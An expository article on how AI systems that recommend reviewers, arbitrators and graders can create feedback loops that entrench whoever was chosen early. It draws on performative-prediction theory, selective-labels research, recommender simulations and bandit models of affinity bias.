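# Feedback loops when AI recommends who is appointed to judge

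## How a recommended appointment can affect the next one

In a feedback loop in the appointment of evaluators, one appointment changes the chances of the next. Evaluators are people whom an institution appoints to judge others or their work, such as journal reviewers, arbitrators, expert witnesses and exam graders. Software now helps fill these posts by scoring or ranking candidates, and some of it runs on large language models. If the software relies on past appointments, these soon include appointments it recommended. Researchers want to know whether such loops keep the makeup of the group of evaluators from changing, and whether fairness rules written for one round of selection still work after many rounds.

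In a hypothetical example, a law firm's system ranks three equally good labour arbitrators, Adams, Brandt and Chen, by their number of past appointments. Adams has six and the others have five each, because a case once came up at short notice in her town. The firm appoints the top-ranked arbitrator each time, so after three more rounds Adams has nine appointments, while Brandt and Chen still have five. Her lead has grown from one appointment to four, and her share of all appointments from 37.5% (6 of 16) to 47% (9 of 19). A newcomer reading the list would correctly conclude that Adams is now much the most experienced of the three, but none of the three rounds tested whether she decides cases better. Her share rose because the firm always chose the top name. If it had drawn names by lot, with chances proportional to past appointments, her expected share would have stayed at 37.5%.

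### What the system takes in and where people decide

A recommender of evaluators scores or ranks the people in a pool, which is everyone it can recommend. The pool is usually smaller than the set of qualified people. The recommender may use CVs, publications, past appointments and ratings of earlier work. In peer review, it often mainly produces a similarity score, which estimates how well a reviewer's expertise fits a paper, usually from texts the reviewer has written.

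*OmniReview* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A language model first summarizes the research question, methods and findings of each of a candidate's publications. The system converts these summaries, along with the original titles and abstracts, into vectors (lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts). It averages the vectors across the candidate's publications and compares the average with the submitted paper's vector. Trained networks then use the comparison to score and rank candidates by suitability.

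In training, one objective uses past appointments by ranking the people who reviewed a paper above other people with publications on the same subject. For a past reviewer with score *s*ᵢ and a qualified person with score *s*ⱼ whom no editor chose, training minimises log(1 + exp(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)), which shrinks as the past reviewer's score rises relative to the other person's. The system therefore learns to imitate editors' earlier choices, along with whatever habit or luck went into them. A second objective works against this by ranking qualified people without a review on record above unqualified ones. Huang and colleagues added it because the usual accuracy measures count recommending a qualified but never chosen person as an error. Of the 2,287,697 candidates in their data, only 150,287, about one in fifteen, appear as past reviewers.

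A recommender can depend on past appointments even when it does not use them directly. *FRONTIER-RevRec* (2025) uses a dataset of 177,941 reviewers and 478,379 papers from 209 journals to compare text-based methods with collaborative filtering, which infers a match from who reviewed what before. The text-based methods did clearly better, but the correct answers in tests of this kind are still the people whom editors chose.

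A human usually makes the final choice. An editor picks from the ranked list, or the two sides of a dispute agree on a name. How much this weakens the feedback loop depends on how often people depart from the list. Simulations of consumer recommenders include this as a parameter. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a user picks from the recommended list with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses from a wider set by personal taste. An editor who rarely looks below the fifth name has a high adoption rate, however much freedom the journal formally allows.

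The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS), a US federal agency, keeps a national roster of labour arbitrators and shortlists them without ranking them by record. Under FMCS's *Arbitration Policies and Procedures from the Code of Federal Regulations*, in force since 2019, the agency draws seven names at random from arbitrators near the hearing. Unless the parties' contract prescribes another method, each side numbers the seven in order of preference, and the agency appoints the person with the lowest combined number. FMCS's *Requests for Arbitration Panels* (2026), an interim rule from August, keeps both steps. The parties may well prefer a familiar name, but the random draw gives arbitrators with few cases a chance of being shortlisted. A recommender that replaced the draw with a ranking by experience would remove that chance, even though the parties' choice would formally stay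 the same.

### Three kinds of feedback

*Record feedback* occurs when an appointment adds to the track record from which the system computes the next score. Adams gained her lead this way. Institutions' rules create the same loop without any software. To join the FMCS roster, an applicant must normally submit five recent awards (written decisions) from cases in which they served as arbitrator, so a person normally needs appointments to become easier to appoint. FMCS reduces this barrier by offering a second route, a training course followed by a single award or an apprenticeship. An older version of the rules also let FMCS remove an arbitrator as unacceptable to the parties, based on how often it had proposed the arbitrator and how often parties had selected them. The 2019 version no longer includes that ground for removal.

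*Successor feedback* occurs when appointed evaluators influence who later qualifies as an evaluator. Reviewers help decide which papers a journal accepts, accepted papers lengthen their authors' publication lists, and journals recruit new reviewers from people with long lists. If reviewers favor work that resembles their own, a form of affinity bias, the next generation of reviewers will resemble them. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) simulates a community in which the scientists who submit most also review most. A parameter sets how strongly reviewing depends on submitting, and at zero only topic match determines who reviews. The topics of accepted papers cluster around the prolific scientists' tastes from the first round, because of who reviews. The clustering grows in later rounds as scientists' research interests shift, which also changes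 their tastes as reviewers.

*Participation feedback* occurs when people leave the pool because institutions rarely choose them or serve them badly. For example, a freelance exam grader who receives two batches of scripts a year while her colleagues receive ten might find steadier work and let her registration lapse, so the next ranking would not include her. Fixed costs speed this up. FMCS charges every arbitrator on its roster an annual listing fee, which is a greater burden for someone with one case a year than for someone with thirty.

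A remedy for one kind of feedback can leave others in place. If an institution deletes past appointments from its scoring formula, it stops the most direct feedback through candidates' records, but its reviewers still influence their successors' publication lists, and graders who were discouraged do not come back. Machine-learning researchers study the general situation, in which using a model changes the data it later receives, as *performative prediction*.

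### What nobody learns about the person passed over

After the third round the firm has nine of Adams's decisions to study and only five each from Brandt and Chen, none of them recent. It will never know how Brandt would have decided the last three cases. Statisticians call this *selective labels*, meaning that performance data exist only for the people who got the appointment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to 2017 work on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial, but it cannot observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have appeared. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives an example closer to appointments, in which an employer observes a candidate's job performance only after hiring the candidate.

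Overrating a candidate is easier to detect than underrating one. Suppose a system overrates one candidate, Adams, and underrates another, Chen. If Adams is appointed, her poor decisions may eventually expose the first mistake. The second can last indefinitely, because Chen is never appointed and there is no new evidence to correct it.

This problem can be partly avoided when several people make appointments by different standards, because a candidate whom one of them passes over might be appointed by another. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when such differences allow an analyst to recover the missing information, and describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong. The approach would not work if every journal in a field adopted the same recommender and followed it closely, because the editors would all overlook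 the same candidates.

Film recommendation systems also create feedback loops, but errors in recommending appointments do more harm and are harder to correct. A reviewer whom a journal uses too often helps decide whose papers get published, while a film that a streaming service shows too often plays no part in choosing which films get made. A streaming service can also notice a bad recommendation quickly because its viewers make millions of choices, whereas an arbitrator may hear only a handful of cases in a year.

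The quality of a judgment is also harder to observe than enjoyment of a film. A party who lost an arbitration knows only that it lost, and its opinion of the arbitrator will reflect that. *Position* (2026), a proposal for reforming peer review at machine-learning conferences, notes that authors' ratings of their reviewers largely follow the scores those reviewers gave, and that a fair but negative reviewer may suffer retaliation. Reviewers who know that authors will rate them have reason to write vaguely or to pad the list of a paper's strengths. Ratings can also have the opposite effect. In *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026), a simulation with language models as reviewers, ranking the reviewers by a chess-style rating made scores steadier but favoured the more critical styles. The simulation ran for only a few rounds, so it shows only the start of a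 drift. A recommender that treats ratings as a measure of good judgment will carry their bias, in either direction, into its recommendations.

### The Matthew effect and a test for entrenchment

The idea that advantage goes to those who already have it is much older than recommender software. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and simultaneous discoveries, and unknown scientists too little. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. He also used the French Academy's "41st chair" to describe people excluded by a limit on places. The Academy has forty seats, so it shut out Descartes, Molière and Proust, and any institution with a fixed number of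 places will exclude people as able as those it admits. When a dispute needs only one arbitrator, the second candidate is always left out, even if equally able.

Two decades later, Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) described the broader idea of cumulative advantage, in which gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". Retirement, boredom, rising fees and a full diary could all dampen a popular arbitrator's advantage. Software can strengthen cumulative advantage. Daniele Barolo, who audits language models at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, told Computer Weekly for *Can LLMs understand scientists?* that when a list is sorted by citations, its top authors get read and therefore cited again, in a "reinforcement loop".

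A small group that receives most of the appointments may deserve them. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concedes that real differences in quality should produce some concentration of research grants, but objects that path dependence amplifies those differences. *Entrenchment* is the narrower condition in which the makeup of the evaluating class persists because of past selection rather than differences in ability.

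One can tell the two apart by asking what would have happened if the early luck had gone the other way. If Brandt had received the short-notice case, the same three rounds would have left Brandt with nine appointments and Adams with five. The outcome depends on who was lucky early, so Adams's position is entrenched. If Adams had been the better judge and the system had been able to detect it, she would have finished ahead either way. Real institutions cannot rerun their history, but they can make a similar comparison when chance or a near-tie decides who gets an early opportunity. They can check whether the lucky candidates keep receiving more appointments than the equally able unlucky ones, and whether a blind comparison of their work shows any difference that would justify the gap.

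Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) ran a test of this form on Dutch research grants in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. The programme funded every early-career applicant above a cut-off score and nobody below it, so applicants just above and just below the cut-off were nearly identical. Of those just above, 26% later won a mid-career grant, against 10% of those just below. The winners had not pulled ahead in publications, citations or h-index (a combined measure of the two), though they may have had time to write better proposals.

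Part of the gap was participation feedback, since 59% of the narrow winners applied for the later grant but only 40% of the narrow losers did. Dividing the figures gives success rates of about 44% and 25% among those who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won, so their lower application rate accounts for roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points. Grants are not appointments to judge, and the comparison covers only people near the line, but the same method can be used for any roster with a cut-off.

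Arbitrators learn by arbitrating, so after nine cases Adams may really be better than Brandt. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found something similar among British applicants. In the whole sample, winning an early grant led to more research income later but to no other difference in academic output. Women who won, however, improved their citations and their influence in their field more than women who did not. If an appointment trains the person who gets it, a later skill gap does not show that the first choice was right. The blind comparison therefore has to use work from before the first appointment, or the institution has to give both candidates the same practice.

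### What models, experiments and records can show

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models a team of twelve that hires its own replacements from two types of people. Starting from a majority of nine to three, the team takes a median of 12 replacements to return to balance if members have no preference for their own type, and 56 if they add one unit, on the model's log-odds scale, to their judgment of each applicant of their own type. Under these assumptions, a chance majority can outlast the people who formed it. Arbuzov has not estimated this preference from a real panel, and real committees may not have one that strong. The same model offers mechanisms for 31 known patterns in human and machine judgment, which he takes as a sign that it is flexible, not that it is correct.

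Experiments, and comparisons of near-ties like those at the Dutch cut-off, can establish causation, for instance that an early award raises the chance of a later one. Each tests one link in the feedback loop, usually over a short period. A conference that assigned some reviewers at random could learn whether the people the recommender picks write better reviews than those it ranks lower, but not who will be reviewing in ten years.

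Appointment records cover the long periods that experiments miss. They can show whether the same people keep returning, how fast newcomers enter and who drops out. But several causes produce the same pattern in the records. An arbitrator whom FMCS has proposed forty times and the parties have chosen twice may be a poor judge, expensive, or unknown to the lawyers who do the ranking.

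## Formal models of a recommender retrained on its own appointments

A mathematical model lets researchers rerun the history of a roster from a different starting point. The most developed theory of this kind is performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers who look risky, which makes them more likely to default. A recommender of arbitrators could have a similar effect if a high score brings an arbitrator more cases and therefore more practice.

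Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so makes itself wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Simon's argument uses a square with the forecast on one axis and the outcome on the other. A continuous curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, at least once. It may meet the diagonal several times, and then the starting point can determine where forecasts settle. With several such points, the effects of early luck could persist in a roster of evaluators.

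### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once an institution uses the model, and call D the *distribution map*. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a data point z, its *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

This is the average error on the data that using the model produces. In ordinary machine learning, the choice of model doesn't change the data, so θ would appear only in the error.

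Most institutions cope with changing data by retraining. They collect data under the current model, fit a new model that minimises error on those data, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call this *repeated risk minimisation*. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, because it has the least error on the data its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model can be either one without being the other.

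Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Arbitrators do not appear in their paper, but the same numbers can describe a roster with two groups of them, A and B. The model predicts that a case goes well with probability ½ + θ for group A and ½ − θ for group B. The actual probabilities are ½ + μ + εθ for group A and ½ − μ − εθ for group B, where μ is the difference from ½ without any recommender and ε is the strength of the feedback from predictions to outcomes.

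With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, if the model treats the groups alike (θ = 0), 70% of group A's cases go well and 30% of group B's. Retraining sets the new θ to half the gap just observed, which is μ + εθ. Successive models therefore have θ = 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, approaching μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.267. The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

| Model in use | θ | Predicted for A | Actual for A | Actual for B | Mean squared error |
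|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats groups alike | 0 | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.250 |
| First retrained model | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 25% | 0.190 |
| Stable model | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal model | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.170 |

The stable model predicts both groups' success rates exactly, but its use has widened the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 53. The optimal model widens the gap to 60 points and predicts 80, yet it has the lowest error. This is because squared error is the sum of how unpredictable individual cases are, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a success rate *p*, and the squared mistake in the predicted rate. Moving group A's success rate from 76.7% to 80% lowers the first part from 0.179 to 0.160, while exaggerating the gap adds only 0.010. An institution that asked its engineers to minimise error after deployment would therefore reward them for pushing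 the groups further apart.

### When retraining settles down

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining reaches a single stable model. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The measure for data is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
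- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the error changes as the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the error as a function of the parameters. A high γ means a steep-sided bowl with a well-defined lowest point.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model θ_PS, and after *k* rounds

‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If they start a distance *r* apart, the data they produce are at most ε*r* apart. The slope of the average error then differs by at most βε*r* between the two data sets. Because the error curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, this difference can move the lowest point by at most βε*r*/γ. So one round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees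 exactly one model that retraining leaves unchanged. Taking that model as one of the two gives the formula, because retraining then moves only the other model, bringing it closer.

In the roster example β/γ = 1, so each round of retraining cuts the remaining distance to a quarter. The same happens to an accidental bias. Suppose the two groups are equally good (μ = 0) but the first model wrongly predicts 80% for group A and 20% for group B, so θ = 0.3. Three rounds of retraining reduce θ to 0.075, then 0.019, then 0.005, which is almost zero. Under the theorem's conditions, the recommender therefore exaggerates a real difference between the groups, but a purely accidental one disappears in the long run.

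Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing, and that a stable model and an optimal one are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the error changes with the data. When feedback is weak, the two models are nearly the same, so an institution loses little by simply retraining. The strength of the feedback on any actual roster of evaluators has to be measured, because the theorem does not determine it.

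### Learning, steering and what an audit can find

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. *Learning* means fitting the data as they currently are. *Steering* means moving people or outcomes to where they are easier to predict. If φ is the model now in use and θ a proposed replacement, the performative risk of θ is the sum of

- its error on the current data, D(φ), and
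- the change in its error when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ).

Suppose the roster's managers replace the stable model (0.267) with the optimal one (0.4). On the existing data, the new model has an error of 0.197, compared with 0.179 for the old one, so the switch is a mistake if judged only by how well the model fits that data. Once the new model is in use, group A does better and group B does worse. This steering lowers the new model's error by 0.027 to 0.170 and accounts for the whole improvement over the old model.

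An audit of past cases would not easily reveal any of this. At a stable point, the model is by definition the best available for the data its use produces, so those data cannot refute it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. An auditor who checked the stable roster would find that the model predicted 76.7% of group A's cases would go well, and that 76.7% did. The records would not show that the figure would be 70% if the institution ignored the scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that one can verify stability with data from a single model, whereas verifying optimality requires comparing every candidate model on the data its own use would produce.

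Old versions of the model can supply some of the missing evidence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if the response is linear and constant, three successive models are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. In the roster example, the three models are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625. The steps between them are 0.05 and 0.0125, and the ratio of the second step to the first, 0.25, is ε. Subtracting the feedback from the second model gives 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.2, the original μ. The method fails once the model has stopped changing, because both steps are then zero. It also fails if the caseload or the parties' preferences drift over the same period, because the steps then combine the drift with the feedback. An institution that wants to use the method has to keep its early models and the data behind them.

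### Rosters with a memory

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use, not on earlier ones. Under this assumption, the extra 13 percentage points in the example roster would vanish as soon as the institution stopped using the scores. Real records last longer, since Adams's nine appointments stay on her CV even if the law firm changes its software.

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) add memory with a transition map that determines the population's next state, and hence the new data, from its current state and the model in use. In one version, a fixed fraction of the population responds to the newest model each round and the rest carries over. If that fraction were a fifth, the extra 13.3 points on the roster would fall to 10.7, 8.5 and 6.8 over the three rounds after the institution dropped the scores, so about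 half of the effect would remain.

Memory also makes it harder for retraining to settle. The condition for convergence becomes ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which requires ε to be below ½ instead of below 1 when β and γ are equal. Brown and colleagues show why with an example in which each outcome equals 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (current model). Retraining sets the current model equal to the previous outcome, so the same influence enters twice and each change is 2ε times the one before. At ε = 0.6 that factor is 1.2, so the model never settles, though it would without the memory term.

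Even this extension leaves out the kind of memory that matters most for entrenchment. The theorem requires that a single model, used repeatedly, leads to the same final state from any starting point. The law firm's rule of appointing whoever has the most past appointments breaks this requirement, because the same model used in every round puts whichever of Adams, Brandt or Chen got the short-notice case permanently ahead. The theorem therefore allows for memory that fades, but not for a lifetime tally under a winner-takes-all rule. Brown and colleagues present their guarantees as conditional, because nobody has a clear way to check how sensitively the world responds to the model.

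They also simulate groups that react at different speeds, using three copies of the credit records of 18,357 people. One group adapts to the newest lending model at once, one adapts a round late and one two rounds late. With moderately strong feedback, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. When the lender waited for all groups to catch up before retraining, the gap was 2.09%. The difference between groups then disappeared. Arbitrators who learn early which words in a CV raise their score might gain a similar temporary advantage, which would matter more if appointments from those years stayed on the record.

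In other models, the pool itself changes. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the state is each group's share of the population, which changes with the model's accuracy for that group. This is a form of participation feedback.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that using data from earlier deployments can speed convergence to a stable model, but Hardt finds the opposite for language models trained on a growing pool of real and model-generated text. If a tenth of each round's additions is real, and the original pool was as large as one round's additions, then by his formula about two thirds of the first model's error remains after 100 rounds. Less than a hundredth of a percent would remain if the developers trained only on the newest batch, with the same tenth of real text. The growing pool corrects errors more slowly because the old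 errors stay in it and each new batch is a smaller part of the total. A recommender trained on every appointment an institution has ever made might be slow to change for the same reason, although Hardt's calculation concerns text, not careers.

### Shortlists, cut-offs and mixtures of models

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change in the model makes only a small change in the data, but cut-offs violate this assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students just below a threshold of predicted graduation receive extra help and their chances of graduating jump. A shortlist of five also has a cut-off. The editor considers the fifth candidate but may never see the sixth, even if their scores differ only slightly.

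There may be no stable model when appointments depend on a cut-off. For example, a system might predict whether an arbitrator can hear a case promptly. If the prediction is above one half, everyone books her and she is late. Otherwise, she has time and is prompt. A system retrained only on the latest round would predict 0, then 1, then 0 again, indefinitely. Farina and Perdomo use the same mathematical example, without the arbitrator, and show that retraining on all past rounds together removes the oscillation. The predictions then approach one half, which is the optimum in this case.

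Farina and Perdomo prove that if an institution runs a *no-regret* algorithm and draws one of its past models at random for each new case, the resulting mixture of models is approximately stable. A no-regret algorithm is a learning method whose average error, over many rounds, comes to match or beat that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, whatever data arrive. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond to predictions. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm if the error is strongly convex with bounded slopes, and after T rounds the mixture's distance from perfect stability is at most proportional to (log T + 1)/T. Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite work by Anagnostides and colleagues showing that finding a single stable model under strong feedback is PPAD-hard, roughly as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general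 game.

The result extends to data that depend on the whole history of models, so it covers rosters with any kind of memory. But it guarantees only that no fixed model would have had a lower average error on the data that arose. If those data contain nine of Adams's cases and five of Chen's, the comparison excludes cases that Chen might have heard but didn't. Farina and Perdomo also note that in the worst case a stable solution has the highest possible performative risk. The theorem for mixtures applies when an institution draws a model at random from its archive. In practice, institutions usually deploy their latest model, and the theorem does not show that this model is stable.

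### Which differences survive retraining

Hardt asks what retraining converges to when feedback is strong. He writes the expected outcome as *a* × (stable signal) + *b* × (current prediction), where the stable signal is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video on a streaming site. Each round of retraining adds the same signal again and passes the first model's influence through the feedback once more, so that influence shrinks relative to the signal.

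If *b* is below 1, plain retraining converges to a multiple of the stable signal. If feedback is stronger, the developers have to keep the predictions from growing without limit, either by penalising large predictions during training (regularisation) or by rescaling the predictions to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proves that, with rescaling, the predictions converge to the direction of the stable signal for any positive feedback, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. The absolute numbers change, but the ranking of candidates comes to match the signal. In his example, a click depends 90% on how prominently the site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, and retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

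This is the most encouraging result in the theory for appointments, because it suggests that a bad start need not be permanent, even when reputation counts for far more than skill. But recovery could be slow. In the 90/10 case, the bound on the initial distortion shrinks by a tenth per round, so about 35% may be left after ten rounds. For a journal that retrains once a year, ten rounds take a decade, and some candidates will have given up by then.

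The proof also assumes equal feedback for everyone. When feedback varies, a candidate with signal *s* and feedback *b* ends up with a score of *s*/(1 − *b*), and the order can change. Suppose Chen is the better arbitrator, with a signal of 0.6 against Brandt's 0.5. Brandt publishes his awards, so each appointment greatly improves his reputation (*b* = 0.6), while Chen's cases are confidential (*b* = 0.2). Retraining converges to 1.25 for Brandt and 0.75 for Chen, so Brandt stays ranked first even though he is the weaker candidate.

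Hardt's proof also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, although deployment may make some much rarer. If users always pick the first name recommended, some cases disappear because there are no outcomes for anyone else. Brown and colleagues make the related observation that retraining only exploits what the institution already knows and never explores. FMCS's random shortlists come closer to meeting the proof's assumption, although the parties may still never choose some arbitrators.

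A stable signal only needs to be independent of the model, so it can reflect things other than merit. If law firms have a lasting preference for arbitrators from certain universities and rate them accordingly, that preference is part of the signal, and retraining will preserve it.

### Simulations of recommenders trained on their own output

Theorems describe where a process ends under strict assumptions, while simulations can show how particular algorithms behave along the way. Most of these simulations concern shoppers, listeners or viewers. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users who each choose one item per round, with ten new items arriving each time. It tests four common types of recommender, based on popularity, item content, social ties and patterns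 in past choices. It compares these with a random recommender and an ideal one that knows what each user would actually like.

In one condition, Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders once, after 50 rounds, and observed the next 50. In the other, they retrained them in each of the 90 rounds after the first ten. They averaged the results over ten simulated worlds. They measured how similar two users' choices had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen, and compared the result with the same users' similarity under ideal recommendations.

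After a single training, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified. This effect grew with the number of rounds, without a matching increase in how much users liked their items. Users who benefited less tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to another user's. If journals are the users and reviewers the items, editors would converge on the same reviewers more than the fit of expertise warrants, and journals of unusual scope would get the worst matches.

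Two recommenders could make users equally alike but differ in how evenly they spread choices over items. The system based on patterns in past choices spread them less evenly than the one based on content. This is a modest argument for text-based reviewer matching over collaborative filtering, in addition to the better accuracy reported in *FRONTIER-RevRec*. Chaney and colleagues also warn that tests on data gathered under one recommender favour similar recommenders. A journal that tested a replacement on its own past assignments would therefore tend to keep the kind of system it had. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the training data to offset the recommender's influence made users less alike and served them better.

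Later simulations start from real behaviour. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. With most of the recommenders tested, the feedback loop concentrated purchases on fewer items overall, although each person bought a wider range.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by an overlapping team, qualifies the second half of that finding. It uses a smaller set of Amazon data, with 1,021 users and 1,448 items, and listening records from the music site Last.fm covering 366 people and 9,254 artists. At the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often could show more varied choices than people who followed them less. But with the adoption rate held fixed, each person's variety fell over time under every recommender and in both data sets.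 The adoption rate mainly changed the level from which it fell. Similarly, a survey that compared journals on a single date could find a wider range of reviewers at journals that rely on software, even while the range was shrinking at every journal.

Some of this decline may come from the simulated users, whose choices depend on habit and popularity even when they ignore the recommender. In both simulations, 40% of the options they then consider are generally popular items, 40% are items they have often chosen before, and only 20% are new to them. Editors probably have similar habits, but nobody has fitted these percentages to editors. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) replaces the formula for users with language models that play them, and retrains the recommender on their choices after every cycle. In a study of appointments, this would replace an arbitrary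 rule with whatever preferences a language model has about experts.

The simulated markets differ from a roster in several ways. Any number of people can listen to a song on the same evening, whereas full diaries limit how far appointments can concentrate. Two other differences would make concentration worse on a roster than in the simulation. Chaney and colleagues mix new items into everyone's recommendations in every round, whereas newcomers to a roster have no guarantee of being seen. Their simulation also lets each user choose an item only once, whereas a satisfied law firm can appoint the same person repeatedly. None of the simulations includes successor feedback.

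## Formal models of evaluators who shape their successors

Models of successor feedback, in which current evaluators help choose future ones, come from computer science, economics and physics. Most describe hiring, clubs or academic careers, and they usually leave out the separate step in which a system draws up a shortlist, so they need some adaptation to apply to AI recommenders.

### When a group looks better because it is larger

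Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, model an institution that hires one person at a time and puts everyone it hires on the hiring committee. Candidates belong to groups, and each group *i* has a fixed average merit μᵢ that the committee never observes. What it observes is, on average,

perceived merit = μᵢ × f(group *i*'s share of past hires),

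where f never falls as the share rises. Starting weights, which count as earlier hires, represent the committee's makeup at the outset. Each hire from one group raises that group's share and lowers everyone else's. This is affinity bias at the level of a whole committee.

In one of their examples, two groups have true merits of 0.4 and 0.6 and starting weights of 100 and 10. The bias is proportional, so f is a group's share of the total weight. The weaker group's perceived merit is then 0.4 × 100/110, or about 0.36, and the better group's is 0.6 × 10/110, or about 0.05. If the better group's share is *s*, it looks better only when 0.6*s* exceeds 0.4(1 − *s*), which means a share above 40%. Its share starts at 9%, and the committee would have to hire 57 members of the better group in a row to raise it above 40%.

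Faw and colleagues treat the committee's task as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and learns only about the machine just played. They measure failure by *regret*, the total merit lost by not always choosing the best group. Under a good algorithm, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to the number of hires, the average loss does not shrink.

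A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the estimated value of each option, with a larger bonus for options that have less data, and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus normally ensures that a good option is tried again after an unlucky start. Here it leads only to an occasional hire from the neglected group. That group's share keeps falling, so each new observation of it looks worse than the last. The favoured group seems to improve with every hire, although its merit has not changed.

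Faw and colleagues prove that when the better group has a true merit of 0.9 and a starting weight of 10, and the worse group has a true merit of 0.8 and a starting weight of about two million, UCB has at least a 99% probability of hiring from the worse group at least 99% of the time. Lock-in can occur even without such an extreme start. From any fixed starting weights, a lucky early run for the worse group can shift the shares far enough, and the chance of this does not shrink to zero however long hiring continues. In simulations of 20,000 hires, UCB and two other common algorithms sometimes hired mostly from the worse group even when the better one began with more weight.

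A committee that knew its bias exactly could divide each rating by the group's share of the weight. The average would then be right, but the division would also magnify the noise. For the group with one eleventh of the weight, dividing multiplies each rating by 11 and the variance of the noise by 121. The committee would need 121 times as many observations to match the precision of an unbiased committee, and more if the group's share fell further.

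### Giving each group a turn

Faw and colleagues analyse a remedy in which the committee hires from every group in turn. After a set number of turns, the committee drops any group whose average rating is below the highest group's by more than a threshold. It then halves the threshold and begins a longer round with the remaining groups. Taking equal turns moves the groups' shares toward equality. When the shares are equal, the bias shrinks every group's rating by the same factor, so the ranking is correct.

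The turns have to continue long enough to dilute the starting weights. In the example with weights of 100 and 10, the better group does not look better until the committee has hired 171 people from each group. A committee that stopped sooner and kept whichever group looked better would keep the worse one.

No method can do much better than taking turns, which requires no knowledge of the bias. Under proportional bias with K groups, even an algorithm that knows the bias exactly has regret roughly K² times that of the ordinary problem, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because most groups hold a share of about 1/K or less, which shrinks the visible differences between them by a factor of K, and detecting a difference K times smaller takes about K² times as many observations.

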